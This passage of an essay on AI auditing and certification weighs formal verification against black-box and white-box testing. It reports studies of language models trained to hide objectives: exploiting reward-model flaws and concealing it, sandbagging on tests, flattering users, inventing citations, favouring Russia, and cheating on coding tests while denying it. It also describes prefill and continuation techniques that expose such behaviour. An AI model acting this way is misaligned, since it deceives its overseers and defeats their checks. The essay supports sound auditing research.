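Engineers had earlier tested collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those had been random draws from the region and none had failed, the clean-run formula would put the failure rate below 2 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. But if the network failed in one ten-millionth of the region, that many tests would have an 86 per cent chance of missing the failures. A proof can't miss them, however small the failing part is. Sampling methods such as RoMA estimate how common failures are, which a proof does not do.

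When a property is false, a counterexample shows that a failure exists but not whether it would happen every week or once in a thousand years. An assessor would need to sample realistic cases to find out.

A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. Proving the head-on property doesn't establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision, since the network could satisfy it and still recommend turning the wrong way. The proof doesn't cover a faulty sensor either. Katz and colleagues also warn that they could not fully guarantee their program's results, because it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

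### How large a network can these tools handle?

Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They did so by turning a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable can satisfy a list of clauses, such as "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one unit can represent a clause:

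y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

This gives 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the choice satisfies every one. A tool that could always verify networks quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Stanovsky and colleagues cite this kind of result to support their conclusion that the size and complexity of deep learning models make verification intractable. For large language models, they are right in practice. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many useful questions are much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each answered all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions, with a limit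 of 116 seconds per question.

The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, which won the competition.

| Network | Weights | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
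| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but each question about it concerned changes to the pixels of one photograph. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, were hard to verify at less than a thousandth of that size. The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for a certifier, since no tool proved that even one of the tested images was safe from small changes.

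Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. One of the competition's networks, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, was right 83.5 per cent of the time, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent on the same task. Verifiers could prove that its answer would stay right under very slight pixel changes for only 66 per cent of the images.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked the necessary counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave none, although its developers used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write it in two months.

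Some errors in verification tools could go unnoticed. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers in a competition whose winner proved 123. Either ACT is much better at transformers or some of its proofs are false. We can't tell which from the results, because the question setters had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A certifier should ask for such a proof now where a tool offers it, and otherwise run at least two unrelated tools.

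A harder limitation is that many important properties have no mathematical definition. An engineer can mathematically define "1,500 to 1,800 feet away" but not "every image that contains a pedestrian". One benchmark is designed to get around this for text. It takes the numbers that a language model assigns to several wordings of a sentence, draws a box around them, and checks whether a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof then covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, but not the language model that produced the numbers.

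### A blind search for a hidden objective

Inspecting a language model usually means looking for evidence rather than proving a theorem. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could do this by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it.

The objective concerned the automatic scoring that developers use in training. A second model rates the first model's answers, and the first learns to get higher ratings. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents that described flaws in this kind of scoring, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those flaws and to conceal this. The finished model would add chocolate to recipes where it made no sense.

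The three teams with the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it.

This is good evidence that wider access helps, but it doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference. The three successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents. Only one team was in the black-box group, so its failure could have had other causes, such as less experience or bad luck.

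In a later exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, one group trained several models, some of them to sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Another group tried to identify the sandbagging models. Black-box methods failed because those models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, which supports what Casper and colleagues say about fine-tuning. But this training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it could lead to false accusations.

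### Repeating the search on 56 models

Human teams can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent that could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests.

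The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The three best tools all worked without access to the model's internals. In the most successful, a helper model wrote many text openings and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One made the model write the user's next message, and the other supplied the first words of the model's answer. Companies don't always let customers use models in these ways, so an auditor may need more than an ordinary account even for "black-box" work.

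Five tools used the model's internal activity. How much they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of the internal tools on the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Up from 33.5% to 34.4% |
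| From documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

These results weaken Casper and colleagues' case for interpretability, but not their case for white-box access in general, because the agent did not try gradient attacks or fine-tuning. They also suggest caution about the exercise by Marks and colleagues, because its model had learned about its objective from documents, and models trained on documents were the easiest to audit of the types tested here. Nobody knows which type a model with a naturally occurring hidden objective would resemble.

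The investigating agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A tool for inspecting the model's internals detected activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed the clue, and stronger models than Haiku 4.5 now exist.

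### Can interpretability support a certificate?

A language model represents many ideas at once in overlapping patterns of activity, so a single unit rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a much longer list of "features", with only a few active at a time. They then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Another method is the probe, a simple classifier used to detect one piece of information in the activity, such as whether the model represents a user as conservative.

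Casper and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a probe could provide reassurance. If no classifier can tell from a model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably won't tailor its answers to the user's politics. This reasoning holds only if the classifier would have found the information had it been there, and a simple probe can miss a fact that the model stores in a more complicated way.

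Researchers check a feature's label by changing the feature and observing the model's behaviour. If a feature represents hostility to regulation, increasing it should make the model more hostile to regulation, and removing it should make the model less hostile. Tlaie and Farrell describe a stricter check called causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of the model's internal activity they think matter for a behaviour, replace the rest with activity from other inputs, and see whether the behaviour persists.

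Interventions can also create false evidence. One AuditBench tool altered the models' internal activity along a direction associated with honesty. The models then often reported faults they did not have, and the auditing agent wasted time on them. Its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate with chat alone.

Tlaie and Farrell say that white-box access lets evaluators reveal latent harmful capabilities whatever the setting in which a model is used. White-box methods are meant to do this, but they don't do it reliably. AuditBench's results on models with a hidden bias against AI regulation show both the use and the limits of these methods. For one version of the model, an agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which is a white-box tool. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

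A certifier would also need to know how often a method reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. AuditBench can't provide this rate, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour and a run could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses.

Even if an investigation never wrongly flagged a model, a clean report would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault and an investigation finds 47 per cent of such faults, roughly what the internal tools achieved on the easiest models. A clean report then lowers the chance of a hidden fault only from 10 to 5.6 per cent. If the investigation finds 22 per cent, the average success rate of all the tools on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. A clean report therefore can't yet justify granting a certificate, though an interpretability finding can justify refusing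 one once a behavioural test has confirmed it.

### What developers object to

Developers have good reasons to protect their weights. A competitor who copied them would get the result of an expensive training run, and a criminal could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Tlaie and Farrell also warn of theft by governments. Casper and colleagues point to less respectable motives, since an audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

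Some companies also argue that outsiders don't need such access. In 2021, during EU discussions of a draft of the AI Act, Google said that other methods, such as examining inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for source code, which shows little about a trained network. But it is wrong if it extends to weights, because no number of queries could have proved the head-on property of ACAS Xu.

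An auditor can do much of this work without receiving a copy of the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor sends programs to the developer's computers, which run them on the model and return the results. The auditor could first write and debug the programs on a mock model. Grey-box access is more limited and reveals only some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. This helps guide a search for failures, but it isn't enough for gradient attacks or fine-tuning.

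Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. If the lender let an auditor see the value of h₁ for any applicant, the auditor could work out all four of h₁'s weights from four well-chosen applicants. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a developer challenge a particular request and having someone else decide. They acknowledge that building an interface that is flexible, thorough and secure is still a research problem.

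Auditors could instead work at the developer's premises, using computers they can't copy data from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest could reduce the remaining risk of leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may take more secrets with them than an auditor would.

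Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible for now. They therefore focus on remote evaluation, with protections such as secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer that even its operator can't read. Because these protections and qualified staff add cost, they propose starting with the most advanced models and the highest-stakes uses. They also note that the EU already requires the largest online platforms to give auditors access to source code and relevant data.

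These objections are weakest for small networks, where an assessor can also learn the most from inspection. If someone stole the loan network's weights, the lender might lose a trade secret, but the public would be in little danger. The lender also assesses its own network under the AI Act and could run a verification tool without showing the weights to anyone. For the largest language models, leaks are much more dangerous and the internals are much harder to interpret. The best reason to give white-box access to those models is so that auditors can run gradient attacks on them and fine-tune them.

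### Which access each claim needs

| Claim in a certificate | Least access needed | How an assessor could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails less often than a stated rate on a defined population of cases | Black-box, with known correct answers | A random sample, with a failure bound |
| A stated property holds for every input in a region | White-box | Formal verification, if the network is small enough and the property has a mathematical definition |
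| A determined attacker will struggle to make the system fail | White-box, or de facto white-box | Gradient and black-box attacks together; finding nothing is evidence but not proof |
| Further training won't bring out a dangerous ability | Permission to fine-tune | Fine-tuning followed by new tests |
| The model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test | White-box, or de facto white-box | Lowering its suspicion internally and comparing behaviour |
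| The training data represent the people the system will judge | Outside-the-box | Examining the data and how the developer collected them |
| The model has no hidden objective | No level of access is enough today | Every kind of access together gives the best chance of finding one |
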